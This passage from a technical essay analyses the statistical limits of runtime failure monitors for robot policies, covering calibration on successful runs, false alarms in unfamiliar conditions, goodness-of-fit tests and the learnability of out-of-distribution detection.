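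With 50 calibration runs, 1,000 possible successes and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. With a million possible successes, it is almost exactly 5%. Robot recordings can vary in far more than a million ways. Even if each of STAC's roughly 30 comparisons had only two possible outcomes, there would be about a billion possible sequences.

A monitor could avoid the limit by memorising the calibration runs and raising an alarm on everything else. It would catch every failure, but with 50 calibration runs and 1,000 different possible successes, it would also raise false alarms on 95% of new successes. Reducing that rate to 5% would take about 3,000 calibration runs.

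Monitors can work because real failures are not scattered at random among successes. Runs that resemble successful ones tend to succeed, and designers know that an open lid at the end of a run means failure. But this knowledge about failures comes from the designers. It is a stronger assumption than disjoint supports because it specifies how failures differ from successes.

### If the designers knew P exactly

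More calibration runs give a better estimate of P. With a perfect estimate, the designers could set the false alarm rate at exactly δ, with no variation from one calibration set to another.

Someone who knew P exactly, and also knew that failures never overlap with successes, could build a monitor that catches every failure and raises no false alarms on recordings drawn from P. The monitor would flag any recording outside the support of P. In the example with 2N recordings, knowing P means knowing the split. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about images. When the supports are disjoint, the exact density of P is positive for every sample from P and zero for every sample from the other distribution, so it separates them perfectly.

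Without that extra knowledge, the limit on detection remains. The proof with g(τ) also works for a monitor built from perfect knowledge of P, which Proposition 1 explicitly allows the statistic to use. Zhang and colleagues also show that if P and Q overlap, no test can separate them without error. They consider it reasonable to assume that photographs of animals and pictures of house numbers don't overlap, but they call the assumption "untestable". The assumption is even harder to defend for failures, because the early parts of successful and failed runs can be so similar.

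An excellent estimate of P can also be much less useful than exact knowledge. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which P is uniform over a million possible items, and Q is uniform over 10,000 others. Suppose a model of P puts only 1% of the probability in the wrong place, spread evenly over the items in Q. The model then gives each item in Q a probability of 0.000001, which is higher than the 0.00000099 it gives each item in P.

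A designer checking the model on new samples from P would hardly notice the error, because the average log-probability is −13.8255, compared with −13.8155 for a perfect model. If Q covered only 100 items, misplacing 0.01% of the probability would be enough to make them more probable than items from P, and the difference in the average would shrink to 0.0001. Testing on held-out successes therefore can't rule out such an error, and it could in principle affect a detector that scores runs by how improbable they are, such as Xu and colleagues' detector.

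A more accurate estimate of P doesn't always lead to better detection. Zhang and colleagues trained an image model on CIFAR-10 and treated the images it generated as the true distribution, so they knew P exactly. They then trained a second model on 40,000 of these images and stopped early, which left it with a worse fit. They used both models to detect photographs of celebrities' faces. The exact model ranked a random sample from P above a random face 96% of the time, and the worse model did so 98% of the time. The second model's errors happened to lower the probability of faces more than that of images from P. The same errors might have had the opposite effect with a different set of images.

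More data from the unknown distribution would help. In the example with normal scores, the monitor catches a single N(−1,1) failure 0.4% of the time. If 100 consecutive runs came from N(−1,1), their average would be close to −1, ten standard errors below the average for successes, and the change would be obvious. But by then all 100 runs would be over. A monitor that is supposed to stop a run in progress has only one incomplete sample from the unknown distribution. Calibration runs do not add to it, since they all come from P.

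### Goodness-of-fit tests

Statisticians studied this problem long before anyone built robot monitors. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a sample came from a specified distribution, without specifying which other distribution might have produced it. Lehmann and Romano explain in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses* that this is difficult because the set of alternatives is usually enormous, and they know of no general theory of the best test.

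Some tests, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, have power that approaches 100% against any fixed alternative as the number of observations, n, grows. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the proportion of observations below each value with the proportion expected under the specified distribution, and uses the largest gap. This does not conflict with Proposition 1, which concerns decisions about one sample at a time. At any given n, the test can still perform poorly against some alternatives.

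Barron (1989), in *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests*, shows when a test can perform well against all the alternatives at once. He divides the possible outcomes into cells and considers every distribution whose cell probabilities differ from those of the specified distribution by at least a fixed total amount. If the number of cells that matter grows in proportion to the sample size, there are tests whose error probabilities shrink exponentially for all these distributions together. If the number grows faster, no such tests exist. This result concerns growing samples, so it doesn't apply directly to a single run. But it suggests how hard a monitor's task is, because the monitor has only one run to judge and that run could differ from a success in an enormous number of ways.

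Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, measures how a test's power is spread over the alternatives. In the simplest version of his result, which Lehmann and Romano also prove, the data are k independent normal measurements with standard deviation 1. Under the hypothesis being tested they all have mean 0, and each alternative shifts one of the means by up to H. Let α be the false positive rate and let Gᵢ be the largest difference between the test's power and α when only the i-th mean shifts. Then

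G₁² + G₂² + … + G_k² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(H²) − 1)

The right-hand side does not depend on k, so a test has the same total power to divide among the measurements however many there are.

The proof treats the test's decision as a variable that is 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. Under the hypothesis, its variance is α(1 − α). When one measurement's mean shifts, the power minus α equals the covariance between the decision and a second variable, which depends only on that measurement and has variance at most e^(H²) − 1. There is one such variable for each measurement, and they are independent, so their squared correlations with the decision add up to at most 1. Writing each correlation in terms of the covariance and variances gives the inequality.

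With α = 0.05 and H = 2, the right-hand side is about 2.55. A test designed for a shift of 2 in one particular mean has a power of 64%, which is 59 percentage points above α. By the inequality, no test can do that well for more than seven of the means, even if k is in the thousands. The inequality mainly restricts the detection of small shifts. The limit is much looser for larger ones, and with H = 3 it permits a power of 90% for more than 500 means.

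STAC's running total illustrates this. Suppose that, after rescaling, the 30 distances in a successful run were independent normal values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is unrealistic, since nearby distances are related, but it makes the calculation easy. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum of the distances is in the top 5% for successful runs. Each failure below differs from successes by a shift of length 2 in the 30-dimensional space of distances. A test designed for that particular failure would detect it 64% of the time.

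| How the failure changes the 30 distances | Detection rate using the sum |
|---|---|
| Raises all of them equally | 64% |
| Raises only one | 10% |
| Raises half and lowers half equally | 5% |
| Lowers all of them equally | 0.01% |

The sum is the best possible test for a failure that raises all the distances equally, but other tests are better for other kinds of failure. A monitor that used the largest single distance would be better at detecting a sudden burst and worse at detecting a slight, steady jitter.

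In Janssen's geometric version of the general result, the power of any test against shifts of limited size stays close to α except in a limited number of directions. The maximum number of these directions is the same for every test. The maximum printed in Janssen and in Lehmann and Romano appears to be too low when the permitted gain in power is small, because both divide by that gain, while their proofs support dividing by its square. The maximum is finite either way, and the inequality above is unaffected.

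A test's power remains concentrated in a few directions however many observations it uses. Janssen proves that the same inequality holds at every sample size if the shifts shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as many observations therefore let a test detect shifts half as large, but only in those few directions. Tests that adapt to the data have the same problem. In a later paper, *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, Janssen (2003) concludes that no adaptive test is superior overall.

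He advises finding out which alternatives a test detects best and choosing a test that suits the alternatives expected in the application. Lehmann and Romano agree that the choice requires some knowledge of the possible alternatives. Finding out what a test detects best can be difficult even for classical tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test dates from the 1930s, but Janssen relies on work from 1990 and later to show that it is, roughly speaking, most sensitive to changes in the median. The same analysis would probably be much harder for a score that a large neural network computes from camera images.

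## Why false alarms on unfamiliar successes cannot be bounded

Setting the threshold on familiar successes limits false alarms under P. Users also want a limit under R, the distribution of successes in unfamiliar conditions, but designers don't know R in advance. A guarantee without assumptions about R would therefore have to hold for every R the robot might meet. Some monitors achieve this, but they catch failures no better than random alarms would.

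### The cost of a limit for every R

As before, let g(τ) be the probability that the monitor raises an alarm during run τ. Assume for now that any recording could come from a successful run under some conditions. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the false alarm rate is at most δ for every R.
2. Choose any recording τ, and let R be the distribution that produces τ every time. The false alarm rate under this R is g(τ), so g(τ) is at most δ.
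3. The choice of τ was free, so g is at most δ for every recording.
4. The detection rate under any Q is an average of values of g, so it is at most δ too.

With δ = 0.05, the monitor catches at most one failure in 20, whatever the failures look like.

A limit on false alarms under P alone is much less restrictive. The monitor will miss some possible failures, but it may catch others reliably, as STAC does in the box-closing task. A limit under every R rules out reliable detection of any failure. If a monitor catches some kind of failure 91% of the time, g must be at least 0.91 for some recording, and successes with that recording would set off the alarm at least 91% of the time.

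An R that always produces the same recording is artificial, but the proof works with any distribution over recordings for which g exceeds δ. R can even consist entirely of recordings that could have come from P. For example, with 50 calibration runs, an average of 3.9% of familiar successes score above STAC's threshold. If stiffer lids made those high-scoring successes ten times as common, the false alarm rate would be 39%.

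The earlier example with normal scores shows how much detection the designer gives up. Scores follow N(0,1) for familiar successes and N(3,1) for failures. Suppose OOD successes score higher than familiar ones by up to some maximum shift, and the designer raises the threshold just enough to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% for every shift up to that maximum.

| Maximum shift in the scores of OOD successes | Threshold | Detection rate |
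|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645 | 91% |
| 1 | 2.645 | 64% |
| 2 | 3.645 | 26% |
| 3 | 4.645 | 5% |
| 4 | 5.645 | 0.4% |

If the shift can be arbitrarily large, no finite threshold is high enough to bound false alarms, and a monitor with an infinite threshold never raises an alarm. The designer can't estimate the shift from the calibration scores because they all come from P.

Statisticians have met the same problem in testing whether two quantities are independent once a third is known. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) shows that when the third quantity is continuous, a test that limits false positives for every distribution where this independence holds has no power against any alternative. The paper recommends designing tests so that users can easily judge whether a test suits their problem.

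### Two worlds with the same calibration data

A second argument needs only one kind of run that never appeared in calibration, and it covers both halves of the claim.

Suppose two worlds have the same robot, policy and familiar conditions. Runs of a new kind succeed in the first world, but runs with the same recordings fail in the second. The calibration set contains no runs of this kind, so the designers collect the same data in both worlds and build the same monitor. The monitor raises an alarm on a run of the new kind with probability a.

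- In the first world, every alarm on these runs is false, so the false alarm rate is a.
- In the second world, every run without an alarm is a missed failure, so the miss rate is 1 − a.

The false alarm rate in the first world and the miss rate in the second always add up to 100%. If the monitor has a false alarm rate of 5% in the first world, it misses 95% of these failures in the second. At least one of the two rates is therefore always 50% or higher.

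For example, in one experiment by Xu and colleagues, a fallen cup has spilled its contents on a platform. One robot arm has to stand the cup upright while the other picks up a towel, wipes the platform clean and puts the towel back. The training data contain only white and grey towels, but the researchers used a green one in one test. They set the alarm bands for the diffusion policy using 17 successful runs under familiar conditions.

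Before anyone has tried the green towel, it might grip and absorb like the white towels, or it might have a coating that the cameras can't detect and that stops it from absorbing liquid. The 17 calibration runs and the first camera image of the green towel are the same in both cases, so any score computed from that image is also the same.

In the experiment, some runs with the green towel succeeded and others failed. The diffusion policy succeeded in 26 of 50 runs (52%), compared with 82% under familiar conditions. A flow policy, which is similar but usually generates actions faster, succeeded in 38 of 50 (76%). For a monitor that responds only to the towel's colour, the false alarm rate and the miss rate therefore add up to 1 within a single world. The table gives the expected number of each error in 50 runs.

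| Probability of an alarm on a green towel | Diffusion policy: successes stopped | Diffusion policy: failures missed | Flow policy: successes stopped | Flow policy: failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 1.3 | 22.8 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 12 | 19 | 6 |
| 1 | 26 | 0 | 38 | 0 |

For the diffusion policy, total errors are nearly the same in every row. For the flow policy, never raising an alarm produces 12 errors and always raising one produces 38. But a designer could learn this only by running the robot with a green towel.

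### Unusual, uncertain and failing

A run is unusual if it differs from the calibration runs. A policy is uncertain if it does not clearly favor one action. A task is failing if the robot is not going to complete it. Each of these can occur without the others, though researchers often treat them as the same thing. When the robot wipes up the spill with a green towel, the run is unusual but the task is not failing. In an ordinary run, a policy can be uncertain because there are two good routes around an obstacle. When the robot smoothly lets go of a cloth too soon, the task is failing even though the policy is not uncertain.

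When a score leaves their band, Xu and colleagues conclude that the observations and actions are out of distribution, and they treat this as a sign of failure. The rank argument supports calling them out of distribution, at the chosen false alarm rate, but it doesn't support treating that as a sign of failure.

Researchers have debated the same problem for image classifiers. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that a monitor should be judged by whether it rejects the classifier's wrong answers, since recognising unfamiliar images is only a stand-in for this. They also show that there is no obvious point at which images become unfamiliar. One classifier correctly labelled 93.7% of its original test images, and its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the researchers brightened the images in three steps. A monitor that rejected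 every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

Guérin and colleagues then tested how well a perfect novelty detector could catch a classifier's errors. They simulated the detector with their own record of which images were unfamiliar, and tried it on 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two classifiers each. In 18 of these 54 tests, the unfamiliar images belonged to none of the classifier's categories, so any answer about them was wrong. The perfect detector still typically missed more than 7% of the errors in these tests, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, and in those tests it also rejected many correct answers.

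A robot that has to wipe a platform may still succeed when the towel is an unfamiliar colour, such as green. The new colour is more like a change in a photograph's brightness than a new category. A new category guarantees an error if the classifier has no label for it, as when one that can answer only "cat" or "dog" is shown a frog.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many of these methods don't measure novelty properly either. Some measure how far an image's features, the numbers a classifier computes from it internally, are from those of the training images. Others measure how uncertain the classifier is about the image's category. A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks didn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so it gave dogs almost the same features as cats. A detector based on distance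 ranked dogs as more unusual than familiar images only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Methods based on uncertainty can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones. They could barely distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar photographs that contained several objects and so had more than one correct label.

Uncertainty can still be useful for detecting errors. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues compared how well methods from several research fields identified a classifier's mistakes. The best overall was one of the simplest, the classifier's confidence in its top answer. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues. A classifier that splits its confidence between two labels for a familiar photograph is more likely to be wrong about it. An alarm on that photograph would be a mistake for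 a novelty detector but could be helpful for an error detector. A false alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret until the designers have decided which of these the alarm is meant to detect.

Li and colleagues also point out that an image can be improbable under the training distribution without being likely to come from another one, since that depends on how probable it is under the other distribution. A similar calculation applies to failures. Let p(x), r(x) and q(x) be the probability densities of a recording x under P, R and Q, and let w_P, w_R and w_Q be the shares of all runs that come from each. Then

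odds of failure given x = w_Q·q(x) / (w_P·p(x) + w_R·r(x))

Calibration runs provide information only about p(x). For a green towel, p(x) is close to zero, so the odds are roughly w_Q·q(x) / (w_R·r(x)), and the designers have measured none of these terms. With better knowledge of P, they could tell more reliably that the towel is unusual, but not whether the robot will manage to use it.

### The case for alarms on novelty

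Joris Guérin later co-wrote *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which recommends using novelty monitors as a precaution, alongside separate monitors that look for signs of error. He and his co-authors tested the idea on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft.

Their novelty monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of visual complexity) and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. The error monitor compares the network's internal activity with the activity recorded during correct detections. The researchers tested both monitors on 2,212 runway images that were not used to train the network, and then on the same images with blur, fog, noise and other defects added. The table gives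 some of the results per 100 images.

| Images | Network wrong | Errors caught by novelty monitor | Correct results rejected by novelty monitor | Errors caught by error monitor | Correct results rejected by error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Mild noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
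| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

With heavy noise, the novelty monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. The error monitor caught only about one error in 17, which supports the case for novelty monitors, since noise that causes the network to make errors can also disrupt a monitor that relies on the network's internal activity. With mild noise, the novelty monitor still rejected almost every image, although the network classified about 68% of them correctly. In terms of the two-world argument, a was close to 1, so the miss rate was zero and the false alarm rate was almost 100%. The novelty monitor also caught few of the errors caused by medium frosted blur, perhaps because the blur has little effect on the four properties the monitor measures.

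Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such defects are rare in practice. They also acknowledge that all their monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

Whether rejection is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a failure than to stop a success. If it is c times as bad, rejecting every run of a certain kind is better than accepting them all when c is greater than the ratio of successes to failures. This ratio is about 2.1 for runway images with mild noise. With the green towel, it is 1.1 for the diffusion policy and 3.2 for the flow policy. Failing to find a runway could contribute to a crash, so caution makes sense there. It is less clearly justified if the worst outcome is a wet table. In both cases, the designer needs to know how often runs of this kind fail, and calibration on familiar successes doesn't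 measure this.

Another defence of novelty alarms is that operating outside the intended conditions is a problem in itself. Aviation regulators expect designers to specify the conditions a system is meant to work in, such as a range of approach angles. An alarm that an aircraft has left this range is correct even if the network would have found the runway. In the test with the original images, a monitor that checked the aircraft's position and attitude rejected 20.5% of images, including many that the network got right (15.9% of all images). If these alarms are treated as warnings of failure, more than three quarters of them were false.

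Novelty also becomes a worse guide to failure as policies improve, because the better a policy copes with unfamiliar conditions, the more of a novelty monitor's alarms are false. If a monitor raised an alarm for every green towel, 52% of its alarms would be false with the diffusion policy and 76% with the more successful flow policy. Li and colleagues note that users often want a system to cope with modest changes, such as medical images from a different hospital, rather than just flag them.

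### When the recording shows the outcome

The proof for R assumed that any recording could come from a success. This is not true of complete recordings that show the result. If the final image shows a puddle on the platform, the robot has failed to clean up the spill in both worlds, whatever the colour of the towel. A monitor that waits until the end of the run and raises an alarm only if the final image shows a puddle will have no false alarms under any R, and it will catch every failure that leaves a visible puddle.

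This objection is right, and it narrows the claim. If the limit must hold for every R, g has to be at most δ only on recordings that a successful run could produce. The monitor can still raise an alarm on any other recording.

As with detection, the exception helps little while the robot is still working. If the lid is still open 12 seconds into the 24 allowed for closing the box, the robot may be failing or just slow, so the two-world argument still applies. Agia and colleagues faced this ambiguity with their vision-language model, so they gave it the elapsed time and the time limit. Some outcomes are clear earlier, such as when the robot drops the towel out of reach. But recognising that the robot can't recover requires knowing what it can do, which successful runs alone don't show.

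Even at the end of a run, the available images may not show clearly whether it succeeded. Agia and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to judge the box task from the latest image alone. It classified every successful run as a failure because it couldn't identify the lids or tell whether they were closed. When given a video of the run, it classified 91% of the successful runs correctly.

### Where the success criterion comes from

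To treat a puddle as a sign of failure, a monitor needs a success criterion, a rule for which recordings count as successes. Successful runs alone can't teach it this rule, because "every run succeeds" and "only runs like these succeed" both fit any set of successes perfectly. Under the first rule, any alarm on a new kind of run is false, while under the second, any such run without an alarm is a missed failure. The two-world argument therefore applies again, with two rules in place of two physical worlds, and this time it applies even if the recording shows everything that happened.

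The green towel is an example. In one place, Xu and colleagues describe the task as picking up "a white towel" and wiping up the spill. Elsewhere they write only "a towel". Under a literal reading of the first description, all 50 runs with the green towel failed, but the researchers counted 26 of the diffusion policy's runs as successes. A user would surely want this, because the purpose is to clean up the spill. But successful runs with white and grey towels are consistent with both descriptions.

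The same question applies to the towel's position. The researchers require the robot to put the towel back where it was, so every successful recording ends with a clean platform and the towel in its original place. Suppose the robot cleans the platform but leaves the towel next to the cup. None of the successful recordings ends this way, so we can't tell from them whether it counts as a success. Someone has to decide whether the towel's position is part of the task or just something the successful runs have in common.

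Changing the success criterion can also change the false alarm rate. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, most of the detectors that Xu and colleagues tried on real robots raised many false alarms on OOD successes. The researchers note that these runs were often slow or jerky and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. If they did, the same alarms would be correct, even though neither the robot nor the monitor had changed. A strict criterion may be sensible when jerky movements are dangerous, but the designers should choose it before they see which runs set off the alarm. Otherwise, they could remove any false alarm by relabelling the run.

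Success-only calibration already relies on an outside judgement, since someone has to decide which runs belong in the calibration set. Guérin and colleagues show that a similar selection can help with image classifiers. One of their classifiers was wrong about 127 of its 50,000 training images. When they built a monitor without such misclassified images, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of its alarms were still correct. These judgements cover only the recorded examples, so a person or program would have to judge any new runs too.

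A vision-language model can do this because it has information that the calibration runs don't contain. Agia and colleagues give it a written description of the task, and it has learned from other data what boxes and closed lids look like. If it judged every complete recording correctly, it would recognise every failure by the end of the run without any false alarms.

The model's reliability can change sharply from one task to another. Judging from video, GPT-4o accepted only 5% of successful runs in the cloth task, far fewer than in the box task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, accepted 35% in the box task and 84% in the cloth task. Newer models are probably more accurate, but their false alarm rate in unfamiliar conditions still has to be measured or assumed. If the model produced a score, the designers could calibrate it on familiar successes, but that would limit false alarms only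 under P.

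## The cited source and the theorems of learning theory

Agia and colleagues cited *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, by Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), for the claim that these proofs establish. Rohan Sinha and Marco Pavone co-wrote both papers. The cited paper addresses a different problem and does not prove the claim, though it contains two remarks about what a test cannot guarantee. Some theorems about out-of-distribution detection, domain adaptation and learning from correct examples are closer to the claim.

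### What the citation supports

Luo and colleagues consider a robot that repeats a task many times while conditions slowly change, such as an aircraft whose sensors wear out. They want an alarm to sound when the runs no longer come from the original distribution. Two short passages in their paper are relevant to the claim.

In the introduction, they write that it is "arguably impossible to make a distributional claim without multiple samples of evidence". A single strange run might come from a new distribution or be a rare event under the old one. They give this as a reason to study many runs together, but do not try to prove it.

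Later, they define the discovery time as the number of new runs before the alarm. They remark that no test can generally guarantee a bound on this time unless it always raises an alarm, because the new distribution might be almost identical to the old one. They cite known limits on how well any test can tell such distributions apart.

These bounds rely on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An alarm is an event, so a test's detection rate on one run can exceed its false alarm rate by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.01 and the designers accept a 1% chance of a false alarm, any test has at most a 2% chance of detecting the shift from one run and needs at least 67 independent runs for a 50% chance.

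A shift this small usually does little harm. If the distance is measured over both the recordings and the outcomes of runs, the failure rate can rise by at most one percentage point. The part of the claim about detection is more serious because it also applies when failures are common.

Neither passage mentions OOD successes or failure data. The citation therefore gives some support to the detection half of the claim, by showing that a detection guarantee requires an assumption about the size of the shift, but it does not support the false-alarm half. Short proofs establish both halves, but the cited source does not contain them.

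Agia cites the same paper for the remark in his 2026 thesis. He separately states that detection guarantees require failure data, and for that he cites a different paper, by Luo and others, on safety assurances from conformal prediction. That paper's subject is closer to the claim.

### Guessing which run is more recent

The method that Luo and colleagues propose is a good example of what becomes possible with many runs. It works as follows:

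1. Set aside some of the original runs at random, and divide the rest into older and more recent ones.
2. Train a small neural network on pairs of runs, one older and one more recent, to guess which is the more recent.
3. Once the robot is in use, pair each new run with one of those set aside. Let the network guess which of the two is new, and update a running score.
4. Add the new run to the recent group, train the network a little more, and wait for the next run.

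If the distribution has not changed, the new run and the one set aside are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to have come last. Any answer the network gives is right for one order and wrong for the other, so it is correct with probability exactly one half, however good the network is.

The running score W starts at 1. A correct guess multiplies it by 2e/(1 + e), or about 1.46, and a wrong guess multiplies it by 2/(1 + e), or about 0.54. These factors average 1, so if the guesses are fair coin flips, the expected value of W after the next run equals its present value. A process with this property, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a martingale. Doob's inequality implies that the probability of W ever reaching a level C is then at most 1/C. Luo and colleagues set C to 100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

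This bound requires each guess to be fair whatever the earlier guesses were. That is true if the runs are exchangeable and each comparison uses a different set-aside run. The paper's Lemma 2 assumes only that the guesses are exchangeable and that each has the same chance of being right, which is not enough. If a single coin flip decided all the guesses, they would meet the lemma's condition, but W would reach 100 half the time. The gap probably matters little in practice, since the method raised two false alarms (0.67%) in 300 simulated trials without a shift.

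It also detected real shifts quickly. One test used flight simulator images of an aircraft taxiing down a runway. The researchers trained the network on morning and afternoon runs, using one image from each run, and then presented evening runs in order. The method raised the alarm after 14.45 runs on average and detected the change in all 100 trials. An older martingale method took 161 runs on average and missed the change in 34 trials. The new method was close to the limit for this score, because even a network that is always right needs 13 runs to raise W to 100.

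Detection has no matching guarantee. W grows in the long run only if the network guesses right more than about 62% of the time. If a shift is real but subtle and the network's accuracy stays at 60%, W tends to shrink, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is less than one half. The score Luo and colleagues use is therefore an exception to their claim that any such score would eventually grow large if the guesses were not fair coin flips.

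### Many runs or one

Recency prediction could not replace STAC, because a single run can raise W from 1 to at most 1.46. If the designers lowered the threshold to 1.46 so that one run could reach it, half of all first runs would set off the alarm by chance. Luo and colleagues say they do not intend their method to trigger an intervention during a run.

More images of the same run don't solve the problem because they are closely related and may add little evidence. Using more robots helps because each robot's run counts separately. Luo and colleagues suggest that a large fleet could detect even a sudden change, provided the change did not make the robots fail immediately.

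The two false alarm guarantees also cover different periods. STAC's limit applies to each run, so if its false alarm rate is 5% and the robot makes 100 independent successful runs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. The 1% limit for recency prediction covers all future runs together.

A test on real hardware shows another difference, between warning that conditions have changed and predicting that a run will fail. A robot floating on an almost frictionless table had to steer towards a docking target, and after each run the researchers covered a little more of the target with a white strip. The alarm came at run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30. The alarm correctly warned that conditions had changed, and it was useful because someone could have restored the target in time. But run 21 succeeded, so a monitor using the alarm to predict that run's outcome would have made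 the mistake that the false-alarm half is about.

### When a detector is learnable

Learning theorists study whether any procedure can turn enough data into a good detector for all the distributions it might face. This is a broader question than whether one calibrated threshold works. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) give an answer for OOD detection in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper.

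In their setting, a learner receives n examples from the in-distribution and no others. It then chooses a detector from a given class, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The test data are a mixture that contains an unknown share p of OOD examples. The general version also sorts in-distribution examples into categories, but a success-only detector has only one category. To apply the theory to failures, let P be the in-distribution and let Q be the OOD distribution. If all errors count equally, the risk of a detector is

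risk = (1 − p) · (false alarm rate under P) + p · (miss rate under Q)

OOD detection is learnable if some learner's average risk approaches the lowest risk in the hypothesis class as the number of training samples n grows, at a rate that holds for all the distributions under consideration.

Fang and colleagues first find a condition that learnability requires when p could be anything from 0 to just under 1. For every p, the lowest possible risk must equal

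(1 − p) · (lowest false alarm rate) + p · (lowest miss rate)

where different detectors may achieve the two lowest rates. The reason is that the examples contain no information about p. The learner has to choose the same detector whether failures are rare or common, so that detector must be nearly the best at avoiding false alarms and also nearly the best at avoiding misses.

Most classes include a detector that never raises an alarm and one that always does, so the lowest value of each rate is zero. But if some recordings can come from both successes and failures, no detector has zero risk, and the condition fails. Theorem 4 of the paper then implies that OOD detection is not learnable over all pairs of distributions, unless all the detectors in the class agree about every recording. For example, if every success and every failure produces the same recording, any detector must either flag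 it and be wrong about every success, or accept it and be wrong about every failure.

This supports the detection half of the claim, but a problem that is not learnable in this sense may still allow a useful monitor. In the earlier example with normal scores, successes follow N(0,1) and failures follow N(3,1), so a threshold of 1.5 gives false alarm and miss rates of 6.7% each. Detection still isn't learnable here, even by someone who knows both distributions, because the threshold with the lowest risk depends on the failure rate p. It is 1.5 if half of all runs fail and about 3.0 if only 1% do. A calibrated threshold avoids this difficulty because the designers fix the false alarm rate instead of trying to minimise the total risk.

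Fang and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't depend on p or the threshold. They measure a detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random failure as more suspicious than a random success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Their Theorem 6 shows that, by this measure too, a class of rankings is not learnable over all pairs of distributions if its rankings can disagree about the order of two recordings.

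For example, suppose successes produce recordings A and B equally often, while failures produce either always A or always B. A detector that ranks A as more suspicious has an AUC of 0.75 if failures produce A and 0.25 if they produce B. Ranking B as more suspicious reverses these figures. Every ranking averages 0.5 over the two cases, and successes are the same in both, so calibrating on them can't reveal which ranking is right. This result is closer to the detection half than Theorem 4 is, because its difficulty comes only from not knowing Q.

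### Restrictions on the distributions

Zhang and colleagues had already pointed out that no test can be perfect when two distributions overlap. Fang and colleagues show that removing the overlap is not enough if the class of detectors has limited complexity. They measure complexity by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of recordings that detectors in the class can divide into successes and failures in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension.

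A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a learner will succeed given enough labelled examples of both outcomes, but this guarantee does not hold when the learner sees only successes. Theorem 5 covers any class of detectors with finite VC dimension in which each recording is flagged by at least one detector and there is no limit on how many recordings a detector can accept. Detection with such a class is not learnable over the full set of pairs of non-overlapping distributions.

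For neural networks, the paper shows that some network size makes detection learnable over all non-overlapping pairs if and only if the number of possible recordings is finite. When it is finite, a learner can eventually see almost all the successes likely to occur and flag everything else, like the monitor that memorised its calibration runs. Digital recordings are finite in number, but no robot will ever make enough runs for this. A single colour image of 200 by 360 pixels, the size in the taxiing experiment, can take 256 to the power 216,000 values, a number with more than 520,000 digits.

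More useful positive results come from limiting which distributions can occur. Suppose the designers have a finite list of possible success distributions, and the recordings lie in a bounded region. Detection is then learnable if and only if the class meets a compatibility condition for each distribution on the list. Given any margin, however small, the class must contain a single detector whose false alarm rate and miss rate are both within that margin of their lowest values, whichever failure distribution accompanies the successes. Enough successes will identify the right distribution on the list, but the designers have to assume that one detector suits every possible Q, because successes alone can't establish it.

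Theorem 12 instead assumes that the possible recordings fill a region of finite size, and that an equal mixture of successes and failures has a probability density between two positive limits throughout that region. If the class has limited complexity and contains a perfect detector for every allowed pair, detection is learnable. The lower limit means that an area without successes must contain failures. The upper limit prevents failures from concentrating in a gap too small for the learner to find. This assumption may describe robots poorly, because their failures can be very alike, as in the cloth task.

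None of these theorems is about successes in unfamiliar conditions. Fang and colleagues want a detector to flag every OOD example. If OOD means unfamiliar, an alarm on a green towel is correct in their setting even when the robot wipes up the spill. If OOD means failed, the in-distribution data must include all successes, familiar and unfamiliar, and calibration runs from familiar conditions are not a sample of that whole set. A positive result for OOD detection therefore doesn't limit the false alarm rate under R.

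### Which assumptions make detection possible

The theorem about non-overlapping distributions limits the class of detectors, and this limit could be why detection fails. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, instead allow every possible detector. They also distinguish two kinds of learning. In uniform learning, the designers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. In non-uniform learning, the learner eventually finds a good detector, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distribution, so the designers cannot know an upper limit in advance.

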